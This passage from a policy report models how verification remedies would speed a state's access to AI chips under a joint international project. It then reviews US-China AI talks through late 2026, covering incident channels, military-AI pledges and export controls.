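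| Rule | First purchase | Years without access before 2036 | Chips bought by January 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | January 2036 | 9 | 0 |
| Ban on later conditions | January 2033 | 6 | 30,000 |
| Inspections in place of recomputation | July 2029 | 7.5 | 15,000 |
| Both | July 2029 | 2.5 | 65,000 |

Used alone, the ban saves three years and the inspections save a year and a half. Together they save six and a half years, because the inspections let the state in before the new condition appears and the ban keeps it in. The members take on more risk, because they rely on inspectors alone until 2033 and, after 2031, sell chips to a state whose small sites they can't fully check. They could reduce the annual quota to compensate.

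The remedies would help an applicant state much less if it wanted model weights. A ban would stop the standard from rising, but the applicant would still have to wait for hardware that prevents copying, or persuade the members to accept a guarded site and an older model.

### Have governments committed themselves to verification?

Governments would have to agree to the remedies, and by late November 2026 the United States and China had made no public commitment to verify anything about each other's AI. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 showed interest in slowing development, but it can't oblige a government to pay for verification or admit inspectors.

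Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that at official talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

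China's commerce ministry says China and the United States held a first session on AI during economic talks on 20–23 September, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the end of President Xi's state visit that week, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one prefers the term "super intelligence", and neither quoted passage mentions verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would tell each other.

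Even an incident channel needs groundwork. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests giving the job to technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Such staff could later help with joint tests of verification equipment. But a notification is only a declaration, which the other government could not check.

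Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

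Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ did not report what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", a position that is hard to reconcile with an international body that could inspect American data centres.

Several specialists doubt that the talks will go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that September's limited results might be close to the most that relations would allow. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest dialogue in which the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating commitments or discussing export controls and access to American models. That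 may be sensible for a first dialogue between rivals, but it excludes the privileges that a joint project would offer.

In an interview during the Shenzhen trip, Trump suggested that the United States could let China buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on renting such chips abroad. Trump's suggestion depends on the age of the chips, so China could expect access by about 2029 even if nobody could yet verify what the chips were doing.
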